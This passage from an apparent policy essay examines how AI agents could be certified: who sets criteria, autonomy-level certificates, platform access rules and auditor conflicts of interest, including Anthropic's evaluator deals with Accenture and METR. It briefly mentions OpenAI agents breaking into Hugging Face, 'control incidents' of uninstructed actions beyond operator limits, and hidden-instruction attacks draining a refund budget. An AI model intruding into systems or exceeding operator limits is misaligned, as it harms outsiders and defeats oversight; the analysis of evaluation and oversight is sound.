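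This is a good reason not to fix a detailed test in law, but a weaker reason to leave assessment to companies, whose staff have the same unreliable tests and more incentive to believe the results. The Assembly committee drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the business groups' letter. It concluded that California lacked a framework for deciding who may audit and how, and that a law could supply one. Kalkar and colleagues would start by checking assessors' expertise and record-keeping, and would require particular methods only after someone has shown that they work. A pilot like Connecticut's suits this stage better than a permanent national scheme, as long as officials are willing to end it if it fails.

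### When official approval makes people less careful

A state-approved assessment could do harm if people trusted it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A vendor might cite its assessment in court, or a shop might stop checking its agent's refunds because an official-looking body had assessed the agent.

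New York City's law on hiring tools shows how little a compulsory audit can achieve. The 2021 law requires employers to have certain automated tools independently audited for bias and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found these audits at only 18 of 391 employers. The law covers tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A job applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that it didn't apply. The Center cites the law as one whose scope is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

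A fairly simple remedy for that problem is to define the covered systems by what they do and make employers register them. It is harder to deal with an assessor that follows the rules and still misses the danger. For more than a decade TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that made breast implants. PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this during inspections that it knew about in advance. TÜV Rheinland had reviewed the company's documents and procedures, and European law at the time didn't generally require it to test the implants.

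The EU responded in 2017 with a law that requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers and to test samples. An assessor could test the shoe shop's agent similarly by posing as an ordinary customer in the web chat, without telling the vendor, and asking for a refund the agent should refuse.

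## Who should write the criteria, and for which risks

A tester who poses as a customer still has to know which refunds the agent should refuse. The criteria specify this, so whoever writes them can decide much of the result before any test begins.

Suppose two refund agents each handle 1,000 test conversations, half with honest customers and half with cheats. Agent A pays 2 cheats and refuses 60 honest customers, while Agent B pays 10 cheats and refuses 5 honest customers. Only A passes if the criteria allow at most 5 wrongful payments and ignore refusals, and only B passes if they allow at most 10 wrongful refusals and ignore payments. With an average refund of $60, A's mistakes cost the shop $120 and its customers $3,600, while B's cost the shop $600 and its customers $300. A shop that wrote the criteria to protect its own money would pick A, even though A's mistakes cost about four times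 as much as B's in total. Better testing wouldn't help, because the test results are accurate under either set of criteria.

### What each author knows and leaves out

| Author | Knows best | Would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the agent works and how it has failed in testing | Tests their own agents would fail; losses that fall on others |
| Buyers | What failures cost them and how their staff really use the agent | Harm to their customers and to outsiders |
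| Standards bodies | How to word a requirement so that different assessors apply it alike | Anything too new or too disputed for the members to agree on |
| Legislatures | Which harms the public won't accept | Technical detail |
| Affected people | Harms that no log records | Harms they can't see, such as a data leak |

Writing criteria takes both technical knowledge and value judgements. An engineer can estimate how many honest customers a stricter fraud check would turn away, but has no special authority to say how many is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have lawmakers rather than assessors decide which risks call for intervention. The public may see it differently. In a Fathom poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop guardrails for AI.

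Affected people are the hardest to recruit to write criteria, since someone who has lost $60 won't spend two years in committee meetings. They could take part as testers instead. Kalkar and colleagues point to a framework by Gabriella Waters, one of their co-authors, that puts disabled people and disability advocates on the teams that attack a system, and also tests it in homes and workplaces. A shoe-shop customer who dictates messages, for example, might describe an order so oddly that the agent suspects fraud. A committee of vendors and shops probably wouldn't think to test for that.

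### Official standards work on agents

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee of national delegations, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries. There, the host proposed a standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, which involves attacking a system to find its flaws (Indiplomacy, 2026). ISO also lists committee projects on functional safety and guidance on societal concerns. The committee has a project on how AI systems should log events and is working with ISO's conformity assessment committee on a framework for AI certification schemes (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A draft on human oversight reached a committee ballot in December 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105*.

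These projects cover AI systems in general, but a certifier could use them to assess the refund agent reasonably well by attacking it, reading its logs and checking who can intervene. But international standards usually describe methods and leave the limits to their users, so someone else would still have to decide how many wrongful refunds are too many.

The US effort, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, deals with agents directly. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* proposes "industry-led" standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions on what keeps different sectors from adopting AI. Companies can answer that question, but a customer whom an agent had wrongly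 refused would have little to say about it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions that early engagement may let them shape the standards before these influence procurement and supervision. This is good advice, but such engagement is also how criteria come to reflect the interests of organisations that can afford to take part.

In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. It should give testers a common list of attacks to try, but a taxonomy can't set an acceptable failure rate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September order directed federal agencies to use in place of AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The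 center has changed its name to match.

Other bodies work on how agents identify themselves and connect to other software. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a group on trust and identity for people and agents. Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, reports that the group's remit includes keeping agents accountable throughout their lifecycle. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication than one might expect between two of the main bodies that set web and internet standards. Gaps in the standards seem more likely than contradictions between them, and one gap could easily be how an agent treats the people it deals with.

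Criteria may also overlook the victims of agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves them "dangerously exposed". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, does advise companies to open a channel for reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties. But the practices are voluntary and are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

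### Catastrophes or everyday losses

Anthropic has proposed a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. Kalkar and colleagues give the threshold as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Illinois law and both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risks.

There are good reasons for this focus. A shop that loses money on refunds can change vendors, and a court can order compensation, but neither remedy works after an epidemic. Consumer and discrimination law already covers many everyday harms. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and their time would be wasted on checking returns policies. A narrow threshold also limits officials' power. If any harm could justify blocking a product, a government could block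 one for political reasons and find a harm afterwards.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that criteria built around catastrophe put the developers' agenda ahead of harms that are already common. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know whether a system is reliable, secure and accessible, how it affects their staff's work, and who gains or loses from it. If all the money for training assessors goes into frontier models, the field could become very good at answering developers' questions but remain of little use to a hospital or an employer.

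Small losses can also add up. If 100,000 shops used agents that each wrongly refused 200 refunds of $60 a year, customers would lose $1.2 billion annually. That is more than the damage figure in Anthropic's draft, although no single failure would come close to it. Still, a billion dollars spread across $60 losses is arguably less terrible than 50 deaths.

A high threshold would spare most of Anthropic's business from intervention, and a broader remit could bring more work to the AI evaluation organisations that employ some of Kalkar and colleagues. Neither side's argument depends on these interests, and the two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because different people can write the criteria for frontier models and for refund agents.

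Criteria aimed at catastrophe and buyers' criteria might both miss some risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was probably well under $1 billion, so criteria aimed at catastrophe might not have covered a similar risk. Buyers' criteria might not have covered it either, since Hugging Face wasn't the customer. This is probably the best argument against using a single threshold for the whole field.

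### Certifying how independently an agent acts

Authors who agree on the risks still have to choose what a certificate should describe. Most of the schemes so far describe controls or test results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes a certificate that states the maximum autonomy an agent may have.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and treats it as separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The paper defines each of its five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

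| Level | User's role | What the user does | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An employee handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the employee examines photos of the shoes |
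| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the claim but asks how to treat shoes worn once |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off consequential actions | The agent settles ordinary claims and needs approval for large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and has only an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every claim itself |

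The shoe shop's agent fits level 4 if the employee who approves larger refunds counts as the user. On Jim Reavis's scale it was at level 3, so a certificate that gave only a number would mislead people.

However, it isn't clear that the employee counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a web chat is the customer. The customer can't approve anything, read the logs or switch the agent off, so has less control than even an observer. The scale works well for people an agent serves, but it has no obvious place for someone whose claim the agent is judging.

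To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but is meant to show that the agent acts at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the model, instructions, tools or setting changed. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate, which might help if, for example, a shop's agent had to arrange returns with a courier's agent.

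Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The testers set a pass mark, perhaps 95% of refund claims handled correctly, and let the agent work alone. If it reaches 95%, it is at level 5. If it scores only 88%, the testers repeat the test with a person who can approve or reject its actions, and a score of 96% would then put it at level 4. They keep adding help until the agent passes. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

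This procedure can give an agent a lower autonomy level because it makes mistakes. An agent that never asks for help and gets 30% of claims wrong would fail the first round, so it wouldn't count as level 5, even though it acts entirely by itself. A certifier should also count the decisions the agent makes without asking.

Approval may also mean little in practice. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4, and an employee who has to approve 200 refunds a day may well stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues also accept that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

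The level is still worth stating because it helps the shop decide how much staff time to set aside and helps testers decide where to look, such as at long-term planning in a level 5 agent or at the timing of questions in a level 3 agent. But a level 2 agent with access to the payroll could do more damage than a level 5 agent that recommends shoe sizes. Buyers would learn more from a list of the agent's tools and spending limits that also includes its level.

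### When a platform writes the rules for its rivals' agents

An online marketplace might offer its own shopping assistant, while a customer prefers to let another company's agent log in, compare prices and place orders. Suppose the marketplace admits outside agents only if they follow its security rules. One rule might ban storing passwords, which protects everyone. Another might limit agents to one page a minute, which would protect the servers but make comparing prices too slow to be useful, and the marketplace could exempt its own assistant from that limit.

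*Delegation Rights* applies its economic model to this conflict. The customer is already allowed to search and buy by hand, so the question is who decides whether an agent may do it instead. If the platform decides, an agent company could spend $2 million adapting its product to the marketplace and then be blocked, or have to give up much of its profit to stay. A company that expects this will invest less. If the customer decides, the company can invest with more confidence. But it won't bear all the cost of overloaded servers or leaked data, so it will spend too little on safety.

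Under the paper's compromise, the platform couldn't turn away a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could exclude any agent without a certificate. It could also suspend a certified agent on evidence of fraud, excessive load or a privacy breach, provided it logged its reasons. The agent's maker could then fix the fault, appeal or seek recertification. The certification requirements would cover privacy, load, the limits of the customer's permission, logging, security and responsibility for mistakes.

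Under this arrangement the criteria matter even more than usual, because they determine who can compete. *Delegation Rights* considers three possible certifiers:

- The platform knows its own systems best, but could use safety rules to raise rivals' costs or protect its advertising.
- A government agency has more legal authority and less reason to favour the platform. It may also update its rules too slowly and know too little about the interface.
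- An independent technical body could assess agents against published requirements, while public authorities enforce fair treatment, appeals and limits on conflicts of interest.

The paper accepts the platform's own review for low-risk agents that the platform has little reason to exclude, and leans towards an independent body where the platform and the agent compete. One practical option is to let the platform propose technical limits, since it knows how much load its servers can handle, provided its own assistant must meet them too.

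The numerical support for certification is suggestive at most. Across 14 versions of the model, platform control reduced agent companies' investment every time, and the best form of certification beat both alternatives in 13. But the model's inputs are illustrative, not measured from real markets. The comparison also assumes that certification requirements are set at the level that serves everyone, and a platform writing rules for its rivals might choose a very different level.

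The right rules also depend on the platform. *Delegation Rights* contrasts a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent shops for customers, with one between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. A shopping agent mostly affects the customer and the platform. An agent in a messaging account reads messages from people who never agreed to that, so WeChat has a better case than Amazon for strict criteria, whatever its commercial motives.

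### Evidence that could settle these disputes

Incident data could show which criteria predict failures. A scheme owner would record which requirements each agent met and what went wrong over the following year. If agents with a refund limit built into the payment tool lost a tenth as much as those without one, and a written refund policy made no difference, the scheme could keep the first requirement and drop the second. This would take a lot of agents. If 4% of them failed each year, 500 agents would yield only 20 failures, too few to judge the 51 requirements of a scheme like AIUC-1, whereas 10,000 agents would yield 400.

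Catastrophes are too rare for this method, but near-misses may be common enough. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks the operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If near-misses at frontier laboratories and losses at shops had the same causes, such as overly broad permissions, shared criteria could address both. Otherwise, the criteria should differ. Legislatures should decide how much everyday harm to tolerate in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe, because data can't settle that question.

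The definition of an incident also matters. NIST, NSA and CISA treat what an agent does after an attacker slips it hidden instructions as "instructed", so such an attack wouldn't count as a control incident, even if a customer used it to empty the shoe shop's refund budget. A wrongful refusal probably wouldn't count either. Records kept on this basis would make criteria against hidden instructions and wrongful refusals look unnecessary.

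Adequate records of AI incidents don't exist yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence, sharing information and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

The value of autonomy levels would be easier to test. For a month, the shop could send a random half of its refund claims between $50 and $100 to an employee for approval and let the agent settle the rest. If both groups had about the same number of wrongful payments and refusals, a buyer could learn little about risk from whether an agent needs approval at that level. Other shops would need to repeat the trial, since a shop with less hurried employees might get a different result.

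*Delegation Rights* would require a log of every refusal and its technical reason, which would be the most useful evidence for platform admission. An outside tester could then test the platform's own assistant against the same requirements. If the assistant failed a rule that had kept rivals out, but had caused no more incidents than the agents that passed, the platform would struggle to defend the rule as a security measure.

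## Whether a certifier can be independent of the company that pays it

Even detailed criteria leave a certifier some discretion. Suppose the limit is 5 wrongful refunds in 1,000 test conversations, and the shoe shop's agent has made 5 clear ones and a sixth that is doubtful. A certifier that hopes the vendor will hire it again next year has a reason not to count the sixth. Most commercial certifiers are in this position because they work on the company-pays model, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

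### Money, choice, other business and careers

A certifier can depend on the vendor that pays it in four ways. The most obvious is money, since a certifier that gets half its income from one vendor can hardly afford to fail it. The second is the vendor's power to choose its certifier. If somebody else makes that choice, the vendor can still pay the bill but can't replace a strict certifier with a lenient one. The certifier may also sell the vendor other services, such as consulting, that are worth more than the assessment. And its staff may have worked for the vendor, hope to work there, or share its view of which risks matter.

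The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that assess AI, has proposed rules for outside evaluators who work inside an AI company. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and covers financial and other business ties fairly well. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find. The evaluators' funding should also continue if their report is unflattering. But the letter doesn't require that someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

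*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules of AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one hypothetical example, the company being evaluated offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary during the evaluation. A waiting period before evaluators could take such jobs would help, though California dropped a 12-month waiting period from its law on AI auditors.

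Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften a report so that the company will give it access again. This problem is harder to fix, because it can arise even if the company doesn't pay the evaluator, and it will remain possible as long as the company decides who gets access.

### A simple model of leniency

Leniency pays a certifier when the future fees it keeps are larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss that exposure would cause:

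future fees kept > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a vendor pays a certifier $50,000 a year and will stay for five more years if it passes, but will leave if it fails. The certifier would keep $250,000 in fees by passing a vendor that should fail. If exposure would cost the certifier $5 million in lost clients and legal claims, it can expect to make money from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%.

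| Situation | Future fees kept | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $250,000 | $5 million | 5% |
| The certifier also sells the vendor $500,000 of consulting a year | $2.75 million | $5 million | 55% |
| The vendor must change certifier after one more year | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Somebody else assigns the certifier each year | About zero | $5 million | About zero |
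| The certifier has only $1 million to lose | $250,000 | $1 million | 25% |
| Exposure also costs the certifier its official approval, worth $5 million | $250,000 | $10 million | 2.5% |

Re-checks raise the chance that a certifier's leniency is exposed. Suppose that chance starts at 2%, low enough for leniency to be profitable. If an oversight body reopens 20% of the certifier's files at random and catches half of the lenient decisions in them, the chance rises to about 12%, and leniency is no longer profitable. A right to publish findings also raises the chance of exposure, because outsiders can spot a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

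The consulting row shows why a ban on other business may matter more than the size of the assessment fee. The model also has to be applied separately to individuals. An assessor who earns $150,000 and hopes for a $600,000 job with the client would gain $450,000 in the first year by getting it, while most of the $5 million loss would fall on the assessor's employer.

In the model, the certifier knows it is being lenient, which often won't be the case. In experiments by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, people playing auditors gave valuations that favoured their client, even when the experimenters paid them to be accurate. The model also leaves out professional pride, which many certifiers have. It shows the pressure on certifiers but is little help in estimating how many give in.

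### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities backed by mortgages. In the usual account, which Kalkar and colleagues repeat, a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency went to another. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could have made. Several studies help to separate the effects of the conflict of interest from those of the modelling error.

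The clearest evidence on how payment affects a certifier's judgment comes from bond ratings in the 1970s. Early that decade, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors. Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ones. In 1974 S&P began to charge issuers too, and its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

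Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn report that when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This is what we would expect if issuers could shop around for ratings. It is also evidence against the idea that more certifiers will mean better certificates, at least where the assessed company chooses its certifier.

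John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied how credit rating agencies used their discretion in rating 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into slices of different risk. One leading agency often gave AAA ratings to a larger slice than its model supported, and the securities with bigger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Because the analysts were departing from the model, a bad model can't explain the larger AAA slices.

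The evidence on whether analysts favour future employers is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had inflated that company's ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies. Elisabeth Kempf found that Moody's analysts who later joined investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because accuracy impressed employers. A ban on all movement between assessors and AI companies would therefore lose some of the best people. A better rule would be to take an assessor off a client's file as soon as the two start discussing a job.

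### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy is a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

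The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made three main changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

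Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not from the kind of auditor each system attracted.

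Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

This is much stronger evidence than the history of credit ratings, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But it can't show which of the changes produced the result. In the model, assigning auditors at random removes the future fees, and re-checks raise the chance of exposure, so either might have been enough. A scheme that copied only the central pool and let companies keep choosing their auditors might not get the same result.

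The finding about incentives probably transfers to AI, since it doesn't depend on what is being tested. The re-checks are harder to copy, because an AI agent may behave differently each time. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare one number with a legal limit. But if the shoe shop's agent wrongly pays out in 0.5% of conversations on average, an honest tester would expect 5 wrongful refunds in 1,000 attempts and would still find 9 or more about 7% of the time. An inspector who found 9 couldn't conclude that the first tester had lied about finding 5. The certifier would have to keep the exact version it tested and the full test records, so that the inspector could check what the agent did then and run many more attempts.

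Random assignment also needs a fair number of qualified assessors. There may be enough for customer-service agents, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model for loss of control, and choosing at random among three of them would achieve little. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant, whereas an honest report on an AI agent may go to a buyer who doesn't read it.

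### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture as an outside evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

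Anthropic pays Accenture directly but concedes that this isn't ideal. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither source exists yet. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements when announcing them, but the concession doesn't change anyone's incentives.

The other business between the two companies is a bigger problem than the fee. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). An alarming report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business, Accenture shouldn't be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

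Accenture is too large to depend on one client. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. Losing the contract would hurt Accenture much less than a scandal over a false report, though the staff who run the Anthropic account may worry more about losing the contract.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, which now has six people inside Anthropic, comes much closer to that standard than Accenture does. It is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a lot of free computing credits from the companies it evaluates.

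The harder question is what METR may publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) later cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

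METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions relied on the missing material.

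That is much better than a secret edit, because readers know what they can't check. But they still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit cuts to a short list of critical interests, such as intellectual property and security, and set a time limit on the process. Anthropic's stated reason might well fit that list, but its right to remove anything non-public goes well beyond it.

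Critics also doubt that METR is independent in outlook. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The paper quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up the audit. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members often share board members, funders and former employers. For example, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board.

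Gyges's point about authority is the most serious. METR earns no fees that it could protect by being lenient, but its work depends on access that Anthropic could withdraw. If Anthropic withdrew it after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic would look as if it had something to hide. That risk discourages Anthropic from expelling METR but doesn't rule it out.

A shared outlook with AI companies could make METR too trusting. But its mission is to find evidence about the risks of advanced AI, and many of its donors presumably give because they worry about those risks. Their worries could make METR too quick to raise an alarm. Using several evaluators with different funders would be a better safeguard than searching for one with no opinions. Unfortunately, one measure discussed in the talks that Reuters described would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working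 at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for assessment without choosing the assessor. A law would require companies to pay into a fund, with fees scaled to how much assessment their systems need. A public body would approve the fund's budget, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

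Suppose 200 vendors sell recruitment agents, and an assessment costs $50,000 on average. Assessing all of them would cost $10 million, and the fund might need another $2 million for administration and repeat tests. If the 150 smallest vendors paid $20,000 each and the other 50 paid $180,000 each, the fund would raise the full $12 million.

Approved assessors would bid for each job by submitting a plan. The fund's administrator would rule out technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several assessors qualified, the administrator would rotate the work or hold a competition under published rules. A vendor could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't name a replacement.

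The fund would pay the assessor for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering evidence that others could inspect. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying per failure might tempt an assessor to report trivial ones. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could block.

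Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing arrangements.

| Model | Where the money comes from | What limits the payers' control | Main weakness as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors | Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers | The law sets up the fee, and a federal regulator oversees the budget | The fees pay for inspections, while companies still choose and pay their auditors |
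| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can order the review and appoint the reviewer | It usually begins after someone suspects a problem |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions on users' posts | A trust that Meta funds, at first with $130 million over six years | The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts | Meta decides whether to add money |
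| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Fees from clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The brands pay jointly | Brands can decline to join |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | It produces research, not decisions about products |

None of these is quite what Kalkar and colleagues propose. The nearest precedent is probably drug approval in the United States, which they also cite. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and they can't choose a more lenient reviewer. But the law that introduced the fees came with review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the agency disputed their analysis. If AI companies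 agreed to pay into a fund only in return for quick assessments, they could weaken the assessments even without choosing who carried them out.

A single fund would also make the assessors depend mainly on one administrator instead of 200 vendors, and a lenient or politically nervous administrator could influence every assessor. To limit this risk, Kalkar and colleagues would give the fund fixed-term committee members and published rules.

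A voluntary pool could start sooner. Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because no pooled fund exists, but Meta set up its trust without waiting for other companies. Anthropic could put its evaluation money into a similar trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. Anthropic might still decline to add money later, but it would find it harder to punish a particular evaluator for a report.

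### Inspecting the auditors

An alternative is to let companies choose and pay their certifiers, and then check the certifiers' work. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, takes this approach. It builds on a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems and requires them to manage threats to their impartiality, including financial ones. An accreditation body can then examine a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work.

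These rules handle conflicts from other business quite well, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier also pays the accreditation body, so the same problem could arise between them. EU law reduces that risk by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit and can't compete for business. In the United States, certifiers can choose among several competing accreditation bodies. AIUC approves its own auditors, and no comparable body oversees it.

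Financial auditing offers more evidence on inspection. The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better than that, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Still, these failures were common even though most of the firms were experienced and knew they might be inspected.

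Inspection seems to help. For years some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, but the result fits the model, in which even the possibility of a re-check makes leniency less attractive.

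Inspectors can have conflicts of interest as well. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, so its staff could improve those files before the inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who re-checks AI certifiers should keep secret which certifications they will review and limit how soon inspectors can join the firms they inspect.

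Careful auditors have their own reasons to want oversight. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market keeps them from being undercut. If a proper assessment of the shoe shop's agent costs $50,000 and a superficial one $10,000, many vendors will buy the cheaper one unless somebody can tell the difference.

### Can reputation and liability do the job?

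Defenders of the company-pays model argue that a certifier's reputation is worth more than any client. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients that each pay $50,000 a year. If a scandal drove away half of them for five years, it would lose $25 million. Leniency towards one client would keep only $250,000 over the same period, so leniency would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 1%. By this argument, large certifiers need little outside supervision, and UL has kept its reputation although manufacturers have paid its fees for more than a century.

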